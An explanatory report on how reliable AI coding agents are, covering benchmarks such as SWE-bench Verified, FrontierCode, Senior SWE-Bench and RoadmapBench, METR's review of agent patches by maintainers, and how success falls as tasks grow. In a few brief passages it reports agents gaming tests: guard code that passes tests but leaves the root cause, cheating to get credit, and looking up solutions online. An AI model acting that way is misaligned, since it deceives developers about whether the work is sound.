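# Reliability of AI coding assistants on multi-step engineering tasks

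## What does a coding assistant do on a multi-step task, and what makes a solution poor?

AI coding assistants are programs that write and change software using a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer describes a change in ordinary English and the assistant produces the code. Early assistants suggested a few lines, which the developer accepted or rejected. Current ones, usually called coding agents, work on a whole repository, the folder of files that makes up a software project. A coding agent reads and edits many files and runs commands, for example to search the repository or test the program, and repeats these steps until the model determines that the task is finished.

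Coding assistants took about five years to move from completing code to carrying out multi-step tasks. In 2021, the preview of GitHub Copilot finished the line or function that a programmer had started to type, and the standard tests were short, self-contained puzzles. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tested whether models could repair real bugs in real Python projects. The following August, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 of those tasks that human reviewers had checked, and the company's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) tested 18 newer models on the same benchmark. The weakest solved 64.0% of the tasks and the strongest 89.4%. Some of that rise may come from memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different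 benchmark because this one was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its tasks or their solutions in training. Tasks have also grown longer, and by July 2026 researchers had built tests that keep an agent at work for at least twelve hours.

### One task, from request to closing message

A task from June 2026 is a good example because it is small but touches many files. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) took it from jsonschema, an open-source C++ project, and describe it in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They work at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin and the FrontierCode benchmark. The jsonschema program prints warnings from various places in its code. The agent must create one helper function, LOG_WARNING(), that puts the prefix "warning:" in front of a message and always prints it to standard error (std::cerr in C++), the channel that command-line programs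 use to report problems. The agent must then use the helper for every warning in the codebase.

An agent would get through this in roughly the following way.

1. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the tools that the model may call, the project's own guidelines, the current folder and, at the end, the developer's request.
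2. The model replies with a tool call, here probably a search for "warning:" across the repository. The harness runs the search, adds the matching lines to the prompt and sends everything back to the model.
3. The model asks to open the file src/logger.h and the files where the search found something. Their text joins the prompt in the same way.
4. It writes the helper and replaces the old warnings one place at a time. Each edit is another tool call.
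5. It compiles the program and runs the tests. Suppose the compiler stops because one file lacks a reference to src/logger.h. The error text goes into the prompt, the model adds the missing line, and the harness compiles again. The project's guidelines also ask for a new test where no existing one covers the change.
6. The model writes a message to the developer with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

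*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent. The basic loop stops when the model sends its closing message, and nothing outside the model has to confirm that the work is complete. If the model has overlooked a file, its closing message will read the same as if the work were complete.

In ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their output and manages permissions. The choice of harness can substantially affect performance. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness, and GPT-4o's rose from 23% to 33.2% when it moved from one harness to another. Those models are old now, but a benchmark score still measures the model and harness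 together.

Codex resends the entire history with every call, so the prompt keeps growing. The prompt must fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the text it is about to write. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which can fill the window. Bolin explains that when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. The model therefore works from its training, the files it has opened and perhaps a condensed version of what it read earlier. It can't use the contents of a file it never opened, except for what it learned about the project in training.

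### How a grader decides whether the patch works

The assistant's work results in a patch, a set of changes to existing code. On most projects, a maintainer (someone who decides which changes the project accepts) reviews the patch as a pull request and either merges it or sends it back. This kind of review is too slow for benchmarks, so most of them follow the pattern set by SWE-bench.

Each SWE-bench task starts from a pull request that a human developer wrote and a maintainer merged. The agent gets the bug report and the repository as it stood before that change. It can run the tests already in the repository and write its own, but it cannot see the developer's patch or the two sets of tests used for grading. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix, check that the agent has solved the problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests, which passed before the change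 and must still pass, check that the agent has not broken something else. A patch resolves the task only if both sets pass.

Tests of this kind can reject a reasonable solution or accept a bad one. OpenAI gives an example of the first error from the scikit-learn library, where the hidden test required the exact wording of a deprecation notice that the bug report never mentioned. An agent could fix the bug sensibly and still fail. False passes, in which the grader counts a wrong or unacceptable solution as correct, are more important here, and neither set of tests can prevent them where the tests have gaps.

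Lu and colleagues designed FrontierCode to close some of those gaps, and had maintainers write out what they would insist on in a review. The grader runs ordinary tests, and it also runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not captured the problem. It can also limit which files the patch changes and how large the patch is. For style and design, a language model compares the patch with criteria that the maintainer wrote. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that misses one of them scores zero. FrontierCode is much harder for models than SWE-bench. The best model on FrontierCode's October 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

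### Five ways for a patch to be poor

A faulty patch that looks finished does more harm than one that crashes immediately, because somebody notices the crash. Patches that look finished can be faulty in at least five ways.

The most familiar kind of poor solution behaves wrongly in a way that the tests miss. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes an agent that changes an internal routine for merging data and writes a test for the routine, which passes. However, the live endpoint, the address through which users reach the feature, still runs the old behaviour. In 75.3% of the study's failed runs, the agent had either skipped a relevant check along the user's path or checked a substitute for it. This figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents take this shortcut and still succeed. A more serious version of the problem occurs in security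 repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities in mid-2026. The models often added fragile guard code that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. The sample is small, and the researchers chose complex vulnerabilities.

A patch can also deliver the requested feature but break something that worked before, which programmers call a regression. Typically, the agent changes a function to suit one caller and breaks another that relied on the old behaviour. PASS_TO_PASS tests are meant to catch regressions, but SWE-bench Verified takes them only from the test files that the human developer's pull request changed. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran the project's whole test suite and found that some patches that had passed caused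 regressions. Mierczuk and colleagues also saw models fix a security vulnerability but subtly change the application's behaviour in the process.

In an incomplete change, the agent's edits are correct but others that the task needs are missing. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) describes a request to extend a sharing feature across at least five places in an app. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.5, changed one. The benchmark attributes 4–7% of its tasks to this pattern, though some of these verdicts rest on a crude check. Another patch failed because it modified four files when the test required five, and the number of files changed is weak evidence of whether the feature works. *ChainSWE* (2026), where agents repair several bugs in a row in one repository, provides better evidence because it shows an omission causing a later failure. A fix to the hardware-design library amaranth needed changes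 in four files, and the agent edited only two of them. The repair of the next bug was correct, but its test failed because the first fix was incomplete. Upgrading an outside library can lead to the same fault, since every piece of code that uses the library may need to change. *Update from Hell* (2026) found incomplete migration in 78 of 146 failures for one pairing of tool and model, GitHub's Copilot CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

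Human developers also forget to change files that a task requires. *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (2026) reports that 49.5% of the incomplete changes in a set of open-source projects were missing a single forgotten file. Developers could have identified roughly two thirds of the forgotten files from the project's history, because those files had usually changed together with the ones they remembered. An agent that leaves out a file has therefore not necessarily misunderstood the task.

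A patch can also change more than the request requires, which Goel and colleagues call over-editing. In their study, the median model on SWE-bench Verified changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had, but 61% of the extra edits were in test files and 13% were documentation, both of which a reviewer may want. To check whether the code changes were necessary, the researchers took patches that had passed, undid one block of changed lines at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this measure, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own patches.

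The tests do not cover everything a developer meant to achieve, so the method marks some useful code as surplus. When the researchers also ran the program on extra inputs and compared the results with the developer's version, the agents no longer looked tidier than people and came out 4.5 percentage points worse. Of the agents' surplus blocks that the researchers checked in this way, 89% changed what the program does, for example by raising or suppressing an error on some nearby input.

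An assistant that tries to avoid doing too much may do too little, and vice versa, so it has to judge how much a task calls for. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) includes tasks where the request mentions a bug in one code path and the same bug exists in a sibling path. Under the grading criteria, the agent should repair both. An agent strictly told to change nothing beyond the request would presumably leave the second bug unfixed.

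### The LOG_WARNING() patch

That leaves poor structure, where the program does what it should but the code is harder to work with. The agent may write a second version of something the project already has, or make one part of the code depend on another in a way that the next programmer would not guess. Cognition lists reusing existing abstractions among the things that users want but seldom mention. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures such decay by structural erosion (the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions already too complex) and verbosity (the share of lines that are duplicated or needless). The warning task is a three-line example of an unexpected dependency.

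One of the warnings in jsonschema runs over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the helper. With the text shortened, that looks like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n"
              << "third line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
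std::cerr << "third line\n";
```

In C++, << sends text to a stream (an output channel). The maintainer's version sends all three lines to whatever stream the helper returns. The model's version sends the first line there and the other two straight to std::cerr. Since the helper currently returns std::cerr, the two versions print the same thing, and no test of the program's current output can tell them apart. The model may have written to std::cerr because the helper prints the prefix each time, so calling it again for the second line would print "warning:" twice. The maintainer's version also avoids this repetition.

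Now suppose that a year later somebody adds an option to silence warnings. The natural place for it is inside the helper:

```cpp
auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & {
  if (quiet) return discard;  // new: a stream that throws text away
  std::cerr << "warning: ";
  return std::cerr;
}
```

With the option on, the maintainer's version correctly prints nothing. The model's version suppresses the first line but prints the second and third, so the user sees the end of a message without its prefix. If the helper sent warnings to a log file instead, the first line would go to the file and the rest to the screen. Changes like these are ordinary. ROOT, a data-analysis framework from the physics laboratory CERN, has a warning helper that works this way. In *logging.hxx*, the function for errors always returns std::cerr, while the one for warnings returns a stream that discards its output when the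 user has asked for quiet. A programmer who makes such a change edits only the helper, because helpers exist so that one edit is enough, and has no reason to look elsewhere for lines that print without it.

Lu and colleagues treat failure to use the maintainer's form as a blocker, so the model's version scores zero. This is arguably harsh, because the request says that warnings must always print, so adding a quiet option would mean changing part of the current specification, and a reviewer could correct the lines in a minute. Other maintainers might well accept the code with a comment. Still, the weakness is real, and it is easy to miss because each of the model's three lines is valid C++ and sends the right text to the right place. To see the problem, a reader has to consider the helper and the warning together and ask what happens when one of them changes.

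Code like this is locally plausible, meaning that the lines themselves look correct, whatever their effect on the rest of the system. Several of the earlier cases also fit this description. The merging routine worked in isolation, and the edits to two of amaranth's four files may have been correct in themselves. The fault lay in code that the patch did not touch, so someone reading only the changed lines would have missed it.

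## How much code that passes the tests would a maintainer accept?

Maintainers would accept roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reached that figure in March 2026 by showing agents' patches to people who maintain the projects. The study includes no models released in 2026, for which the best evidence comes from benchmarks that try to automate a maintainer's judgement.

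### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation generator Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes on GitHub, where such projects normally review code. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

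Reviewers' standards differ, so METR also checked how often these four maintainers rejected good work. It mixed in 47 human-written patches from the same benchmark that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated most of the human patches as close to acceptable, about 90% of the way on average, which suggests that much of the disagreement was over finishing touches.

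METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a rate of 68% counts as 100%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no correction because every human patch passes the tests. A patch that failed the tests counts as rejected.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment.

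The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. But its size depends on a baseline of only 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in that baseline. With so few patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55%, which would shrink the gap to about 16 points, to about 81%, which would widen it to about 30.

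METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. These values are rough, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. It is even less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but when METR counted only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

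### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. From least to most serious, the reasons were poor code quality (such as wordy code or a breach of the project's standards), breaking other code, and failing to solve the reported problem.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also flagged more of its patches for passing the tests without properly fixing the bug. Claude 4 Opus improved little on accepted patches, but on many tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests, it failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

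A developer can often fix a breach of house style after one round of comments, whereas a patch that misses the bug may need a fresh start. METR gave the agents no chance to revise, although human developers usually get one. It does not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and it thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining quality problems.

The review differed from ordinary practice in other ways too. Projects normally run automated tests and style checks on every pull request and show the results to the reviewer. METR could not run these on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also helped the agents by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. On the other hand, a maintainer might have recognised a human patch that was already part of the project,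 which would make the 68% baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

The study's biggest limitation today is its age. The newest model in it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and METR warns that later models might perform differently.

### Tests that are too weak

Some of the rejected patches passed the tests but did not work. A test compares the program's output with what the developer expected for particular inputs, so it can't catch a fault that only other inputs would reveal. Suppose a function crashes when a column of data has a missing value, and the hidden test uses a column whose last value is missing. A patch that always drops the last value would pass, but it would delete good data from complete columns and still crash if the missing value came earlier.

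In *UTBoost* (2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks and ran them on patches that the benchmark had already marked as correct. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 patches that had wrongly passed. That is nearly ten wrong patches per inadequately tested task, because when a test misses an error, every agent that makes that error can pass. These results concern older agents and are weak evidence of how often a model from late 2026 benefits from inadequate tests.

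Better tests would close only part of the gap METR found between the code that passes tests and the code that maintainers would accept. They can catch patches that don't work correctly, but a patch that maintainers rejected for poor quality may still pass any test.

### Tests that are too strict

Tests can also reject correct code, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Because of the audit, the company advised in February 2026 that people stop relying on the benchmark. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, usually in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the request.

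METR's data seem to conflict with OpenAI's. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. How each group chose its cases helps reconcile the two results. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests would be more common, while METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample. Even if all the tasks OpenAI did not audit are sound, its percentage means that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, have unfair tests.

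These flaws also make very high scores hard to interpret. Goel and colleagues' best model solved 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified in 2026. A model with that score on all 500 tasks fails only 53 of them, so it must have passed at least 29 of the 82 that OpenAI considers flawed. It may have guessed what the tests required, or seen the developer's patch in training, which is the contamination that OpenAI warned about.

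Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now so high that it no longer separates the leading models well. The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that developers are moving to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has 500, all in Python. However, harder tasks do not by themselves make the tests fairer.

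One remedy for strict tests is to tell the agent everything they check. Snorkel AI's website for *Senior SWE-Bench* reproduces a sample request from SWE-Bench Pro that runs to 5,888 characters and names functions and what each must return. Snorkel AI contrasts it with a 549-character request from its own benchmark, written like a message to a colleague. The company picked both examples, and they describe different tasks, but they show the trade-off. Fixed tests can fairly grade an agent that has the full list, but someone else has already made many of the design decisions that a maintainer would want to judge.

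### FrontierCode's scores

Two benchmarks from 2026, FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench, try to grade whether a patch is acceptable without giving the agent such a list. Cognition, which runs FrontierCode, sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own coding models. Snorkel AI, which leads Senior SWE-Bench, sells evaluation data. Both companies stand to gain if customers decide that older benchmarks are inadequate, so their grading methods deserve a close look.

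Lu and colleagues explain that a FrontierCode patch that clears every blocker earns credit for the criteria it meets, weighted as the maintainer chose. A patch that misses a blocker scores zero, so the average score can be lower than the share of patches that pass. Suppose a model attempts a task five times, as in version 1.0. Three attempts clear the blockers and earn 90%, 80% and 70%, while the other two earn nothing. The average score is 48%, but 60% of the attempts passed. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 therefore means that at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably more, cleared every blocker.

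The zero rule also makes scores very sensitive to the number of blockers. If a model has a 95% chance of clearing each blocker, and the chances are independent, it clears all the blockers in a ten-blocker task in about 60% of attempts. With fourteen blockers, that falls to 49%. For a model that clears each blocker 90% of the time, the rate drops from 35% to 23%, a much larger fall in proportion. Real criteria are not independent, but the arithmetic helps explain what happened when Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026 with 43% more blocking criteria.

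Version 2.0 also draws on 55% more repositories than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 67% more files. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Weaker models fell much further. Kimi K3, for example, dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. The models had not got worse, so a score is nearly useless without its version number.

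Even within one version, scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Version 1.0, released in June 2026, had three overlapping sets. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Version 1.1 kept the sets of 150 and 100 tasks, and the 1.1 scores above are for the hardest 100. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, this version gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online.

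In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on version 1.1 for the company's new coding model, less than a point behind Claude Fable 5.1. A month later, Cognition published a score of 23.9% for the same model on version 2.0. Among the eight models it compared, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. This is modest evidence that Cognition did not design version 2.0 to favor its own model. However, outsiders still cannot inspect the tasks, which Cognition keeps private to prevent contamination, and Epoch AI takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard.

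It is harder to establish whether the criteria capture what maintainers want. More than 20 developers each spent over 40 hours per task. They tried to get deliberately bad solutions past their own graders, and wrote valid alternatives to see whether the graders would wrongly reject them. They also wrote four solutions of differing quality for each task to check that the scores were properly spread out. These checks help to make a grader reflect its author's opinion, but they don't show that another maintainer of the same project would agree, and METR's reviewers rejected 32% of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

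Lu and colleagues also report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it inconsistently. In one place the figure covers only false passes, and in another it covers misclassifications in general, which would include valid patches that the grader rejected. The result suggests more careful grading, but the exact number deserves little weight.

Work on version 2.0 of FrontierCode also revealed faults in human code, and some code that projects have merged would evidently fail the benchmark. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the pull request the project originally merged, often because an audit found a subtle problem. One automated audit found a security vulnerability in a project's own implementation, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

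### Basic and tasteful solutions

Senior SWE-Bench has 100 tasks from twelve open-source projects and reports two results for each model. The basic solve rate is the share of attempts whose code behaves correctly. The tasteful solve rate counts only those that also pass four quality checks: a list of criteria for the task, a limit on bloat, a comparison with the project's usual practices, and a comparison with an expert's solution.

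Snorkel AI keeps its requests short by fitting some of the tests to each patch. One task asks for a way to run several steps in sequence, and the human developer's program looks for a folder named "steps". A fixed test would fail an agent that sensibly chose "phases". For feature tasks like this one, an expert therefore writes a general recipe for testing the behaviour, and a second agent reads the patch and turns the recipe into runnable tests that use the patch's names. Another model reviews those tests before they run. Before a task enters the benchmark, this procedure must accept the expert's solution all three times it is tried and reject an empty patch every time.

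Tests may also cover requirements that the request leaves out. In a July talk, published as Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), lead researcher Henry Ehrenberg gave the example of an endpoint that could return 20 million items at once. An agent should limit the output without being told, because no sensible engineer would defend leaving it unlimited.

On the newest leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 has a basic solve rate of 61.8% and a tasteful rate of 39.3%. GPT-6 Astra follows with 60% and 36.8%. More than a third of each model's working patches therefore don't meet the benchmark's standards. The 22.5-point gap for Opus 5.5 is close to METR's 24.2, but this doesn't confirm METR's figure because the tasks, models and judges are all different. The gap does suggest that the problem persists in models newer than those METR tested.

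Quality and correctness don't always improve together. Claude Opus 4.8 has a slightly lower basic rate, which grades behaviour alone, than its predecessor Opus 4.7 (44.2% against 46.8%), but its tasteful rate is much higher (30.5% against 18.1%).

Snorkel AI changed how it scores Senior SWE-Bench on July 30, 2026, so earlier results are not comparable with later ones (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*). Each model now attempts each task three times, and a panel of two models judges quality instead of one. The new panel lowered scores by around 4% on average. The leaderboard also excludes tasks on which a leading model got credit by cheating, and the extra attempts reduced the number of excluded tasks from twelve to five. The same model, Claude Fable 5, led with 29.1% before the changes and scored 34.7% after them.

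| Benchmark and version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.0, hardest 100 tasks (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| FrontierCode 1.1, hardest 100 tasks (as of October 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (October 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| Senior SWE-Bench before the refresh (mid-July 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 29.1% tasteful |
| Senior SWE-Bench at the refresh (July 30, 2026) | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.7% tasteful |
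| Senior SWE-Bench, newest leaderboard | Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.3% tasteful, 61.8% basic |

The three models that tied in July each solved 33 tasks tastefully. Together they solved 55 different tasks this way, but all three succeeded on only 13. Many of the failures were on tasks that another current model could do well, so it is unlikely that the quality checks were impossible to satisfy.

### Does "taste" only codify habit?

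In a Hacker News discussion of *Senior SWE-Bench*, a user called 0xbadcafebee raised a more basic objection to the tasteful solve rate, calling it "codified cargo culting", meaning the ritual imitation of habits that serve no purpose. The user argued that customers pay for software that works, but programmers like to think of themselves as craftsmen, so they present personal preferences as standards and argue endlessly about trivia. On this view, a benchmark that rewards taste would teach models to copy those preferences without making the software any better.

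Snorkel AI responds that its judge assesses a patch by the project's own conventions rather than a universal idea of beautiful code. If a project leaves most of its functions undocumented, the judge should not penalise a patch for doing the same. The threshold is also low. A patch needs to score above 2 out of 5, which Ehrenberg compares to getting better than a D at school.

This answers the charge that the benchmark imposes one reviewer's preferences on everybody, but a project's own customs can be pointless too. That objection is much less convincing when a custom affects how the software works. Ehrenberg mentions an agent that invents a new authentication system for a single address when the project already has one. The next person to fix a security problem would then have to find and repair both. The LOG_WARNING() patch was a smaller example, since its odd form would matter as soon as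 somebody changed the helper. The tasteful rate mixes such faults with matters of style, so we can't tell from it how many patches failed for reasons that a sceptic would accept.

Another user in the same discussion, LiamPowell, doubted that a language model should be making subjective judgements at all. Ehrenberg reports that Snorkel AI did test whether its judges agreed with expert human annotators, and that the two-model panel kept a similar level of agreement while giving more consistent verdicts on the same patch. He gives no figure for the agreement, so readers cannot tell how often the panel's verdict would differ from a human's.

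Even perfect agreement between the judge and the human reviewers would not answer 0xbadcafebee's objection, because a well-calibrated judge will reproduce any pointless habit the reviewers share. Showing that such a habit is useful would require evidence about what happens to the code afterwards, for example whether patches that fail the taste checks take longer to modify or cause more bugs.

A third user asked what a competent human would score. Snorkel AI publishes no such figure for Senior SWE-Bench. The closest figure is METR's 68%, which suggests that experienced developers would score well below 100% if strangers reviewed their work blind. That makes an agent's 39.3% look somewhat less poor, but the two numbers come from different tasks, so one can't be divided by the other as METR did with its own figures.

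## How does success fall as a task gets larger?

Agents succeed much less often on large tasks than on small ones, although the decline is less steep than simple arithmetic predicts. Most of the results so far come from small changes. A human fix for a SWE-bench Verified task is typically about 33 lines, while upgrading a library to its next version can take thousands of lines across dozens of files. Models that solved over 80% of the small fixes in spring 2026 completed fewer than half of these upgrades.

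### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. The agent then finishes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and fewer than 1% of tasks with 500 steps.

An agent with a success rate of p per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of n steps when pⁿ = 0.5, or n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). This gives about 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%, so making errors ten times rarer lets the agent handle tasks about ten times longer. That improvement is barely visible on short tasks, but it can determine whether an agent usually finishes a long one.

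The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Coding agents violate both assumptions.

Errors are not independent, because some tasks suit a model much better than others and because one misreading of a request can spoil every edit that follows from it. For example, an agent might get 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half, for an average of 94.5%. If every step succeeded independently at that average rate, the agent would finish 0.3% of hundred-step tasks. With the two separate rates, it would finish 37% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, or about 18% overall.

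Agents can also recover from a wrong step. They compile the program, read the error message and try again, so a mistake often only delays them. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and describe two runs that each took 32 steps on the same bug. An agent using Kimi K2 read the code first and eventually got a passing test after several failed repairs. An agent using GPT-4 started editing immediately and never got past its errors.

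The number of steps is a poor warning sign for a related reason. Every agent in the study took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, by between 14% and 112%, but harder tasks take longer whatever the outcome. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. This contradicts the idea that each additional step is mainly another chance to fail, but it doesn't show that extra steps cause success, because better agents may check their work more.

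### Upgrading a whole library

*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far success falls on much larger tasks. Its 115 tasks come from real version upgrades of 17 open-source projects in five programming languages. The agent receives the old version and a written roadmap of what the new one must do. The roadmap gives details such as function names and default values, but the agent must work out the code. The median human solution changes about 3,700 lines in 51 files, over a hundred times as many lines as a typical SWE-bench Verified fix.

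One task covers the changes between versions 3.6 and 4.0 of Optuna, a library that tunes the settings of machine-learning models. Its developers released the two versions 164 days apart, and the reference solution changes 7,794 lines in 164 files.

Each roadmap contains 3 to 12 subtasks, with a median of 5, each with its own hidden tests. An agent resolves a task only if it passes every subtask. Xu and colleagues also give each model a completion score, which is the share of subtasks it passes, with complex subtasks counting for more.

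Claude Opus 4.7 resolved the most upgrades in these May 2026 tests, at 39.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 32.2%, GPT-5.4 29.6%, and the weakest of the thirteen models 5.2%. Newer models have since appeared, so 39.1% probably understates what agents can do now.

Success fell with every measure of size. Claude resolved 48% of the upgrades with the fewest changed files but only 19% of those with the most, while Gemini's rate fell from 43% to 8%. Both models resolved about 41% of upgrades under 1,000 lines. Claude did much better than Gemini on medium-sized upgrades, but neither resolved many of over 10,000 lines. A comparison limited to small tasks would have missed most of the difference between the two models. On roadmaps with seven or more subtasks, Claude resolved 15% and Kimi K2.5 resolved none.

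Some of this decline may come from the test conditions. Xu and colleagues stopped every run after two hours, which could hurt an agent more on a large upgrade. The limit probably mattered little for most models, because they resolved few additional tasks after their first 200 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 was still improving after 200 steps, so more time might have helped it. The percentage for each size group is also uncertain, because the 115 tasks were divided into several groups and each model attempted each task only once.

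### Failures cluster in the same tasks

RoadmapBench reports both partial and complete success, so its results can be used to test the chained-step formula. Claude Opus 4.7's completion score was 0.692. If that were its chance of passing each subtask, and a task had five independent subtasks, the model would resolve 0.692⁵ of the tasks, or about 16%. It actually resolved 39.1%. The formula is even less accurate for the other leading models.

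| Model | Completion score | Resolved, if five subtasks were independent | Actually resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.692 | 16% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.627 | 10% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.497 | 3% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.439 | 2% | 20.9% |

The predictions are approximate because tasks differ in their number of subtasks and the completion score is weighted. Neither factor seems large enough to explain the gap. Even if every task had only three subtasks, the minimum, the formula would predict that Claude Opus 4.7 resolves 33% of tasks, below the actual 39.1%. The model's unweighted pass rate could be higher than its weighted score of 69% if it mostly failed the heavily weighted subtasks. But it would have to pass 83% of subtasks to resolve 39.1% of five-subtask tasks with independent errors.

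The better explanation is that failures cluster. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 39.1% of the upgrades, and its overall score implies that it averaged about 49% completion on the rest. Some upgrades are probably easier for the model throughout, and a single fault, such as one that stops the program from compiling, can make several subtasks fail at once. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular project. If an agent handles one part of an upgrade well, it is more likely than its average suggests to handle the next, and if it fails at one part, there is reason to doubt its work on the neighbouring parts.

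RoadmapBench also shows why the "steps" in the formula shouldn't be taken too literally. Xu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in two harnesses. It resolved 39.1% of tasks in OpenHands, averaging 140 turns, and 38.3% in Terminus 2, averaging 59 turns. Terminus 2 uses fewer turns because it makes the model combine several commands in each one. From these results, the formula implies a reliability of 99.3% per turn in OpenHands and 98.4% in Terminus 2. The model resolved nearly the same share of tasks in both, so the per-step figure mostly reflects how the harness divides up the work.

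### A larger drop on a phone app

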